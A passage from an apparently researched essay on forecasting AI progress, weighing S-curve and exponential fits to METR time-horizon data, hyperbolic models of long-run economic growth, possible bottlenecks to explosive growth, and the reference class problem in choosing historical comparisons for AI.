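Their single S-curve can be checked against later models. A logistic curve is more than halfway to its ceiling once it has passed its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could not be much more than about five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was already close to that ceiling with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure that METR's David Rein explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

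The two-part model was much harder to refute, because its forecast nearly matched METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. By then METR could no longer tell the two apart, because its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Longer tasks are expensive to add to a benchmark. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that paying two specialists to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. A shortage of hard tasks can make a trend flatten even while AI is still improving. Any test scored in per cent will flatten as models approach 100%, and METR invented the time horizon partly to avoid this.

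In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the abilities it measures were still improving exponentially.

Growth had already sped up before then. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's earlier update, Time Horizon 1.1, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months amounts to about 3.3-fold a year. Anyone who had extended that trend from March 2025 would therefore have forecast too little progress, as did the people who expected a plateau.

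A slowdown that began in June 2026 would barely change a trend fitted to many AI models, so the newest ones are better evidence on the two-part model. In September, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above the company's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't look like a plateau. But Ge and colleagues allowed for another breakthrough, so they could attribute any further progress to a third technology. Their forecast can be tested only if someone says in advance what would count as a breakthrough.

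### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested curves in a way closer to real forecasting. It fitted each curve to the earlier part of the data, predicted the following months, measured the error, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It did this for four measures: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's own general index of AI ability, a combined mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

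Progress had accelerated on three of the four benchmarks. A pair of straight lines did best across those three, one for models that reason at length and one for those that do not, with the reasoning line about two to three times as steep. WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though there was only about a year of earlier data for it.

None of the eight curves was an S-curve. Several could not have bent downwards because the researchers required their extra terms to be zero or positive. Only the curves whose slope could change, either at a point in time or between kinds of model, could have shown a slowdown. The comparison is good evidence that progress sped up after 2024, but it provides very little evidence about how long the faster pace will last.

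Like Epoch AI, Ge and colleagues attribute the recent surge to reasoning, but they assume that reasoning will level off, as they think base ability did. Epoch AI's straight line for reasoning models has no end. The time-horizon data cannot show which projection is right, for the reason given in the derivation.

### What the horizon measures

To tell whether AI ability is flattening, a forecaster also needs a measure on which each step represents the same increase in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. He concludes that nobody can establish either that AI is improving exponentially or that it is hitting a wall, because both claims are about the size of the steps.

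One example is the uneven steps that Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found on METR's chart in October 2026. In METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI over most of the range, but difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. For some models with horizons in that band, the new estimates fell outside METR's published confidence intervals.

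Fithian and Nguyen say their reanalysis does not challenge the exponential trend. When they plotted their direct estimates of each model's ability and rescaled them, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. So METR's chart seems to track something real, even if hours are not quite the right unit.

METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why the relation between time and difficulty should stay the same for longer ones. If difficulty rises steeply between a week's work and a month's, the time horizon will appear to flatten even if models keep improving at the same pace. If difficulty levels off, the horizon will rise sharply even if models improve only a little. A forecaster could therefore fit an S-curve perfectly to the horizon and learn nothing about the limit of models' ability.

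The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. This changes the slope of the trend very little.

### Horizons on real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that all these curves describe the wrong kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. Naam compares the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time in that work with the length implied by METR's chart, which he estimates by converting scores on Epoch AI's general index. For the same models, the lengths implied by the chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

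The gap is wider at the frontier. Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours for the start of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, implying real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

METR had warned about part of this gap. It says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because each has a clear goal and a computer can check the answer. Its human times also come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. In follow-up work, METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs a test.

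Other evidence supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, METR's staff graded new tests of AI that models had designed and found none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

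Naam is probably right that many readers take METR's hours too literally, but his figures are weaker evidence that progress will flatten. A 133-fold gap is about seven doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's extrapolated figure in roughly two years. His argument for flattening therefore depends on horizons growing more slowly than that, and his evidence that they do covers four months at one company.

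An 80% threshold is also a harsh test of messy work. If a fifth of employees' requests were impossible or too vague for anyone to satisfy, no model could pass the threshold at any task length, and every model's measured horizon would stay close to zero. Naam lists impossible tasks among his critics' objections. Such tasks would distort the level of his figures more than their direction, but they could also make growth look slow.

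The Remote Labor Index is a useful check because people judge the finished projects. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which is fast growth on work that computers can't mark, but a score capped at 100% must flatten eventually.

### Kurzweil and Modis

Ge and colleagues had to assume that no third technology would follow reasoning. Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns assumes instead that, in technology generally, a new S-curve will always take over from the last. His main example is computing, which passed from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers who correctly foresaw the limits of vacuum tubes would still have been wrong to forecast that computers would stop getting faster.

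Whether S-curves add up to an exponential depends on their heights and spacing. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, and a new one arrives every ten years. The total then grows tenfold a decade, or about 26% a year. If the ceilings still rise tenfold but each gap is 50% longer than the last (10, 15, 22.5 and 34 years), growth slows from 26% a year to 17%, then 11%, then 7%.

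Ge and colleagues prove a related result for technologies whose effects multiply. With a fixed set of evenly spaced S-curves, growth is exponential before the first inflection point. After that, the percentage growth rate drops a step each time another technology passes its inflection point, until the last one levels off and progress stops. Constant growth requires a new technology for each one that is exhausted. Kurzweil's law is therefore a claim about the supply of future inventions. The succession of five kinds of computer makes it believable for computing but doesn't guarantee a sixth. Anyone who lists such technologies in hindsight can also choose where one ends and the next begins.

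Modis replies that the succession must also follow an S-curve, because growth in a finite world eventually reaches a limit. He is almost certainly right over a long enough period. But his argument doesn't give a date for the slowdown, and the derivation applies to the large curve as well as the small ones. As long as the total is far below its ceiling, Modis's curve and Kurzweil's will fit the past equally well. Modis avoids this difficulty by placing the present near the middle of the curve. This makes his view testable, but it also puts his inflection point close to the date of his own forecast, the error that Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly found.

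His forecast of internet use shows how easily this happens even when the absolute limit is obvious. The forecast levelled off at about 72% of people, but in the United States about 92% have gone online. People who went online in the early 2000s mostly needed a computer and a home connection, while millions who joined later needed only a phone, so the early data reflected conditions that did not last.

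Modis's failed forecast does not settle the dispute in Kurzweil's favour. Internet use did follow an S-curve, as Modis predicted, and it cannot go above 100% of the population. Modis was wrong about where it would level off, but Kurzweil's method would have given no ceiling at all.

### What can locate a ceiling

Sandberg and colleagues recommend learning as much as possible about the process behind the curve, because that can provide information missing from the early data. For example, the number of internet users cannot exceed the population. An epidemiologist can use the number of people each patient infects to estimate what share of the population a disease will reach, though infections per patient are also very uncertain at the start of an outbreak. Some researchers trust a fitted S-curve once the quantity has passed a third of its ceiling, but that rule works only if they estimate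 the ceiling independently of the fit.

For AI, the most useful candidate is computing power. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If progress had depended only on the supply of new chips, a forecaster would have expected it to slow after 2023. Instead, time horizons began growing faster, so something else must have compensated for the slower growth in computing power.

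Part of the explanation may be that developers moved existing computing power to a better use. *METR Time Horizons* expects the tenfold yearly growth in horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing spending. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, rewards a model for successful attempts at a problem.

This argument can give a rough date for the slowdown because a share cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold a year, while its total grows 2.5-fold. The share quadruples each year, from 1% to 4%, 16% and 64%, and cannot quadruple again. Once it reaches 100%, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. If the share had started at 10%, it would have reached 100% in less than two years.

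The calculation finds a slowdown in one input, and forecasting AI's abilities from that requires further assumptions. Developers might find a more efficient method, perhaps with AI's help. METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that AI abilities there had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the increase in speed to AI's help with the research and reported no bottleneck so far.

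The absence of a bottleneck today is weak evidence about the future, because an input that will run short in two years may cause no trouble yet. But the forecast in *METR Time Horizons* can be tested before any plateau, because its proposed cause can be measured separately. If the share of computing spent on reinforcement learning has stopped rising and horizons are still growing tenfold a year, the explanation is wrong.

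The time horizon itself has no natural maximum and no known limit of this kind. A forecaster who knows nothing about what drives a trend has only a default such as Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

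## Has economic growth been speeding up for thousands of years?

Some forecasters expect economic growth to speed up again. They think the world economy has followed a hyperbolic curve since people began to farm, growing faster in percentage terms as it got bigger, and that AI could return it to that curve. Tom Davidson wrote in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades.

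The idea became famous as a forecast about population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the date was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper allowed an error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster expected social or biological limits to intervene and never believed in the date.

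The formula fitted two millennia of population estimates and then worked fairly well for about three decades, but it began to fail around 1993. World population has risen from about 3 billion in 1960 to more than 8 billion, but its growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved. The formula failed because people chose to have fewer children, a change von Foerster had not allowed for, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek.

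### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of why growth might accelerate. His paper *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Every farmer can copy the design of a plough, for example. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

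Kremer's other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, better technology led to more people, not richer ones, because families grew until income per head fell back to its old level. With land's share of output at about a third, a 1% improvement in technology would eventually support about 3% more people. Population therefore grows in step with technology, and technology grows faster when there are more people. Together these give

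growth rate of population = constant × population

If this rule held exactly, dividing each growth rate by the population would always give the same number. The table shows this ratio for Kremer's figures. Each growth rate covers the period up to the next date in his data.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
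| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.62% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

At the dates shown from 1500 to 1960, the last column stays between 0.5% and 0.7%, which is striking for such a simple theory. The table leaves out some worse periods, such as 1600 to 1650, when wars in Europe and China coincided with no growth at all. Before 1500, the column varies twentyfold.

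Kremer also tested the theory without using growth rates. He compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years, and found that they ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BC. Two random rankings of five regions would match only one time in 120. But the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could have produced the same order.

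### Why the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date

The hyperbolic formula says that

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does.

To find the end date, consider the quantity Z = 1 ÷ Y^B, which shrinks as the economy grows. When Y grows by a small percentage, Z shrinks by B times that percentage. In one year Z therefore falls by

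B × growth rate × Z = B × (s × Y^B) × (1 ÷ Y^B) = B × s

The Y^B cancels out, so Z falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero after Z ÷ (B × s) years. Z can be zero only if Y is infinite. Today's growth rate is s ÷ Z, which gives

years until infinity = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

At 2% growth, the formula gives 50 years for B = 1, about 91 years for B = 0.55, and 500 years for B = 0.1. With B = 1, the economy first doubles in 25 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Any B above zero gives a finite date.

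The formula also gives the growth rate at any point, because an economy T years from infinite output grows at 1 ÷ (B × T) a year. With B = 0.55, an economy growing at 2% a year would be about 91 years from infinite output, and its growth would stay below 30% until about the last six years.

### Roodman's model

David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, fitted this kind of curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry over into later centuries, so that he could simulate thousands of alternative histories and see where the real one fell among them. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

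Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047, and his plain-language essay for Open Philanthropy gives a 95% range of 16 years either side. The date depends on the data he used. It moved to 2060 when he added three estimates from before 10,000 BC and used annual figures after 1950, and to 2041 when he added the early estimates but used figures for every tenth year. When he applied the model to population alone, the median date was 2175.

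Roodman does not think output can become infinite. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse. In one simulation he added natural resources that production uses up, and the explosion turned into a crash.

The model fits the last two centuries poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger jump than the model's random shocks would normally produce. All four data points since 1990 were low compared with the model's predictions.

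A hyperbola with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Starting the formula from the actual rate would delay the end date to the late 2060s. Davidson's more careful correction delayed the predicted start of explosive growth by about 40 years. Both corrections assume that growth will start to accelerate again, although the world economy has grown several times over since 1960 without any lasting rise in its growth rate.

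### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson replaced the single curve with a series of eras, with the economy growing exponentially at a different rate in each. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three eras to estimates of world output going back two million years.

| Era | Time for output to double | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
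| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy grew more than 100 times as fast in each era as in the one before. If the next transition brought a similar jump, output would double about every two weeks. The three-era model fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for Hanson's best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

The model implies that industrial growth has not yet reached full speed and that the doubling time should have been falling from about 15 years towards 6.3. Instead, it rose to about 19 years between 2000 and 2019. Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted in 1900. His preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but it grew 37-fold. A simpler sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, but it suggests that output in the next era could double in anywhere from about two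 and a half weeks to four years.

Hanson's dates for the next transition are even less certain, ranging from 1963 to 2162 depending on the model and on what he assumed the eras had in common. Only two transitions between human eras have occurred, so there is little evidence that they follow any rule. Hanson's forecast also assumes that a faster era is possible, which earlier eras cannot establish.

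### How good are the ancient figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to rest on a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The standard tables rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures, so this agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.

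Estimates of ancient output are derived mostly from population estimates. Roodman multiplied the population of 10,000 BC by a subsistence income of $400 per person a year. For dates before 1500 that lacked an income estimate, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. Under that assumption, world income per person fell slightly in the century of the Black Death, when historians think incomes in Europe rose.

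An error in one population estimate can reverse the pattern. On Kremer's numbers, population grew about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.061% a year from AD 1 to 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed. Roodman used an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% for that date, so an error of this size is possible.

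Roodman tested his model by raising or lowering the uncertain figures, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But he raised or lowered them all together, so the test doesn't show what happens if the figure for AD 1 is too low and the next one is too high.

Archaeologists can also estimate population from radiocarbon dates, because more people leave more remains. In the regional series that Garfinkel examined, growth often came in a burst, which the archaeologists typically linked to the start of intensive farming. He saw little sign of a steady acceleration over thousands of years, but he gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon series cannot help decide the question. He concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as long-run hyperbolic growth, and that nobody knows much about growth before then.

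### Parameters and the record since 1500

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 might be too noisy to show any acceleration, but he did not think this was evidence for separate eras of growth. A model with more parameters (adjustable numbers) tends to fit the data better even if it is wrong. Hanson's preferred model has eight parameters and Roodman's has four, so Hanson's closer fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

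Christiano also pointed to the period after 1500, which has the best data. Growth rose over several centuries, and three exponential curves fit this rise badly. He argued that it was inconsistent to dismiss the ancient figures as folklore while accepting the historians' story of separate revolutions, which relies on similar guesswork.

Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would also produce rising growth after 1500, and need not look like one exponential taking over from another. Part of the rise may also have been a fluke, because potatoes and maize from the Americas allowed populations elsewhere to grow. The data are still rough, and even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. He is right that the record since 1500 is not enough to settle the question, because it contains only one acceleration, which could be the latest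 part of a long trend or a unique event.

Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel defined the hyperbolic hypothesis as a growth rate roughly proportional to output, which means B = 1, but any B above zero eventually gives infinite output. Garfinkel agreed, and in the discussion he reported a regression on population up to 1700 that put B between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth, but Roodman's estimate for population, about 0.5, is at the top of it, so data from before 1700 cannot rule out either view.

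Roodman also complained that people who compare curves by eye rarely say how large or how random they expect the errors to be, so nobody can tell which curve fits better. He had done so for his own model, so he could tell that it failed in the nineteenth century. He told Garfinkel that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are over.

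### What survives without the ancient figures

Losing the early data mainly weakens forecasts of a specific date, such as 2047, because they require a single curve through thousands of years, and no such curve has strong support without that data. Growth still rose between 1500 and the mid-twentieth century, and British productivity still accelerated during industrialisation, though more slowly than people once thought.

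Another acceleration also remains possible. Garfinkel himself reasoned that if growth has jumped twice in human history, the chance that it will jump at least once more is probably above 50%. He gave no timeframe, and a jump could be centuries away. Christiano read the record as "maybe, maybe not", but still considered this an important correction to the assumption that the future will resemble recent decades. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky thinks his case for explosive growth this century would be somewhat weaker if growth had not been accelerating over the long run, but would still stand.

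Research on more recent centuries gives some support to jumps, but not to smooth acceleration. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows 2% in the first year but only 1% a year by the time it reaches 200. The yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. If they are right, productivity grows more slowly than exponentially between jumps, which is even further from hyperbolic growth. But three jumps in about 300 years are a reason not to treat the present yearly gain as permanent.

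### Can AI restart the feedback?

Davidson's argument relies mainly on Kremer's mechanism and much less on the curve. Before about 1880, he argues, economies grew through a loop in which more ideas produced more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Then, in the richest countries, families began to have fewer children as incomes rose, a change economists call the demographic transition. Extra output now raised incomes instead of population, so the loop broke and growth levelled off. This would explain both the long acceleration and the slow growth that Roodman's model failed to predict.

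AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop, because companies could build more of it as output rose, and it would produce new ideas that raised output again. Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy shows why such a loop speeds up growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it adds one unit of each. Doubling labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation the economy can invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6. Tripling them all raises output ninefold, to 36. If the supply of labour could not grow with output, each round would add much less.

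Davidson calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. At 30%, the world economy would double every 2.6 years. He thinks this would require AI to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of work, including research and the use of new technology, so better chatbots for office workers would not be nearly enough.

Davidson put the chance of developing sufficiently capable AI this century above 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth above one third, which gives a probability above 10% that both happen. Elsewhere in the report, he puts his overall estimate at about 30%. In the survey of experts he cites, every respondent thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Davidson objects that the respondents had seen only twentieth-century data and that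 the survey did not mention AI.

Kremer's theory doesn't depend on the ancient data. Many standard growth models, including ones that economists built to explain the last century, also predict explosive growth if machines can replace labour completely. The ancient record would be useful confirmation that the loop once worked as he described. Garfinkel doubts that it did, even apart from the data, because the model gives so much weight to population and so little to institutions, culture and energy sources. Roodman replied that economists count anything that raises output from given inputs as technology, including institutions, and that institutions too may improve faster when more people and societies experiment. This broad definition makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any cause of growth can then count as an idea.

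### Harder ideas

The obvious objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must grow by more than 5% a year to keep technology advancing at the same pace. Davidson thinks human research effort will not grow that fast as population growth slows, so he expects economic growth to slow if AI does not replace labour.

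An AI workforce could grow much faster than 5% a year. In a model by the economist Charles Jones that Kremer discusses, technology eventually grows at the growth rate of the research workforce ÷ (1 − φ), where φ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. If φ is −2, which makes ideas much harder to find over time, technology grows a third as fast as the workforce. A human workforce growing 1% a year would then raise technology by 0.33% a year, while an AI workforce growing 60% a year would raise it by 20%. The loop slows as ideas become harder to find, but it would stop accelerating only if they became harder to find so quickly that extra output could no longer fund enough extra researchers.

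*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research. AI developers can make their systems more capable, or they can make them more efficient, so that the same computing power runs more of them. The model tracks how many times each kind of progress doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If that number is below one for either kind, that kind can eventually slow growth. Efficiency plays the role that population growth plays in older models, because it increases the number of automated researchers. If developers improved only capability, the number of researchers would stay fixed, and in this model a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth.

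### Bottlenecks

Other economists think a few tasks that AI cannot do would limit overall growth. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work and AI takes over 90 of them at no cost. The last 10 hours still need people, so output per worker can rise at most tenfold, however good AI becomes. A tenfold rise over ten years would still mean growth of 26% a year, close to Davidson's threshold. After that, growth would depend on people doing the remaining work faster. Such bottlenecks are a much stronger argument against permanent explosive growth than against a decade of it.

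The main dispute among economists working on the question is now how much growth from AI would be limited by work that is hard to automate or improve, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2017 that automated research could in principle make growth infinite, but that hard-to-improve sectors would hold it back. Charles Jones extended the point to research in 2025, arguing that hard-to-automate steps limit how much AI can speed up the production of ideas. In 2026, Jones and Christopher Tonetti modelled an economy in which AI automates both goods production and research, but growth is limited because human labour improves slowly and other inputs cannot easily replace it.

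Davidson and colleagues reached a different result in 2026, using a model in which innovations in one field help others. In their model, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In the example, AI would take over part of the remaining 10 hours each year, so the limit would keep rising. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how quickly the last tasks will be automated, which we cannot infer from past growth rates.

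Physical work is one likely bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, in which a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the value of doing a little more of it. If computing power is limited, people could keep doing some physical work because automating it costs too much. If computing power is unlimited, people in the model keep working only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. Whether such a task exists depends on robots and materials.

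Forecasting models handle these limits unevenly. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, leaves out new ideas outside AI hardware and software, so growth could be faster than it predicts. It also leaves out explicit resource limits, which could substantially delay the use of AI.

### Would anyone see it coming?

Another objection is that 30% growth is far outside anything on record, since even China never sustained more than 10% while it was catching up with richer countries. Davidson replies that growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 was also unprecedented. The 1400 example relies on the disputed early figures, but the 1900 one doesn't. But both increases took centuries, and a rise from 3% to 30% by 2100 would be much faster.

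Explosive growth should appear in one part of the economy first. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of it in American data on productivity, wages and capital. Five of his seven tests gave evidence against explosive growth, and the other two suggested it might come around 2100. His data ended in 2014, before the present AI boom, so they provide little evidence about AI's effects since then.

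The warning such tests could give depends on how fast the new sector grows. Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubled every one to two years. If it doubled every year and started at 0.1% of output, it would at first add only 0.1 percentage points to growth, too little to notice in national figures. Six years later it would be adding about 6 points. Average growth today is therefore weak evidence against an explosion in the 2030s. But a sector can double easily while it is small and can buy chips, electricity and skilled workers from an economy a thousand times its size. The bottlenecks would matter most once it had grown too large to do that.

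## Which past cases are comparable to AI?

Hanson compares AI with the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity. Each comparison puts AI in a reference class and bases a forecast on what happened to the other members. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how to choose such a class, without finding a general rule.

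### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In his example, nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira become less healthy, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who move there get better. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, and his doctor can't tell from them whether to send him. Venn pointed out that every person or event has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes, each with its own frequency.

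In the twentieth century the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith that might be English people with tuberculosis, if enough of them had gone to Madeira. But his doctor might also have good figures for men over fifty with tuberculosis, and neither class contains the other. The advice helps even less with AI, because the narrowest class is AI itself, which contains no completed cases.

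The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the same problem arise in all the main theories of probability, not only the frequentist theory, which defines a probability as a frequency within a class. The classical theory divides the number of favourable outcomes by the number of equally possible ones, so the result depends on how a forecaster divides up the future. Dividing it into "AGI by 2036" and "no AGI by 2036" gives AGI by 2036 a probability of one half, while dividing it into "by 2036", "later" and "never" gives one third. On the logical theory, a probability is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so someone must decide what counts as the evidence. On the propensity theory, a probability is the physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and for AGI the set-up could be one laboratory or the whole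 field.

Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. Those who accept any consistent set of beliefs avoid the reference class problem but give the forecaster no advice, while those who require beliefs to match known frequencies leave the forecaster to choose which frequencies. Hájek thinks theories that avoid the problem do so only by giving up on guidance. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. Even if a patient's probability of recovery is the doctor's degree of belief, the doctor still has to decide which facts about the patient should determine it.

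Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone who predicts many individual cases at once, though they cannot solve it for one case alone. An insurer with a million customers can compare its predictions with what happened and correct how it groups them. Forecasters cannot do this for the first arrival of AGI, which can happen only once.

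### Five ways to classify AI

AI fits at least five classes that people use in arguments about it.

| AI as | Record of the class | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New software | Thousands of products, very few of which visibly changed national growth | Little effect on the whole economy |
| A general-purpose technology | Steam, electricity and computers all raised growth, after about 80, 40 and 25 years | Large gains after decades |
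| An ambitious research goal | Eleven successes, with a median of 75 years of work | AGI around 2031, counting from 1956 |
| The subject of failed predictions | No forecast of AGI has come true by its date | Distrust of any date |
| A more capable species | Other human species disappeared after modern humans spread | People could lose control of their future |

These classes have different base rates, and they are also evidence about different questions. General-purpose technologies show how long an invention takes to affect the economy, while research goals help estimate when the invention will happen. The spread of modern humans has no bearing on when AGI will arrive, and archaeologists still dispute how far our ancestors caused the other human species to disappear. Forecasters who move AI from one class to another often end up answering a different question without noticing.

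The figure of 75 years comes from a list of successes, which makes research look quicker and more reliable than it is. The 0% record of AGI forecasts misleads in the opposite direction. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon was wrong when he predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. But forecasts of any event that hasn't happened yet must have a record of 0%, as forecasts of powered flight did in 1902. The record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasters, but it provides much less evidence about the event itself.

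### Laplace's rule

A forecaster could avoid choosing a class of comparable cases by using only AI's own record of failure. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. For example, someone who knows nothing about astronomy and has seen the sun rise on each of n days should put the chance of a sunrise tomorrow at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the frequency of successes.

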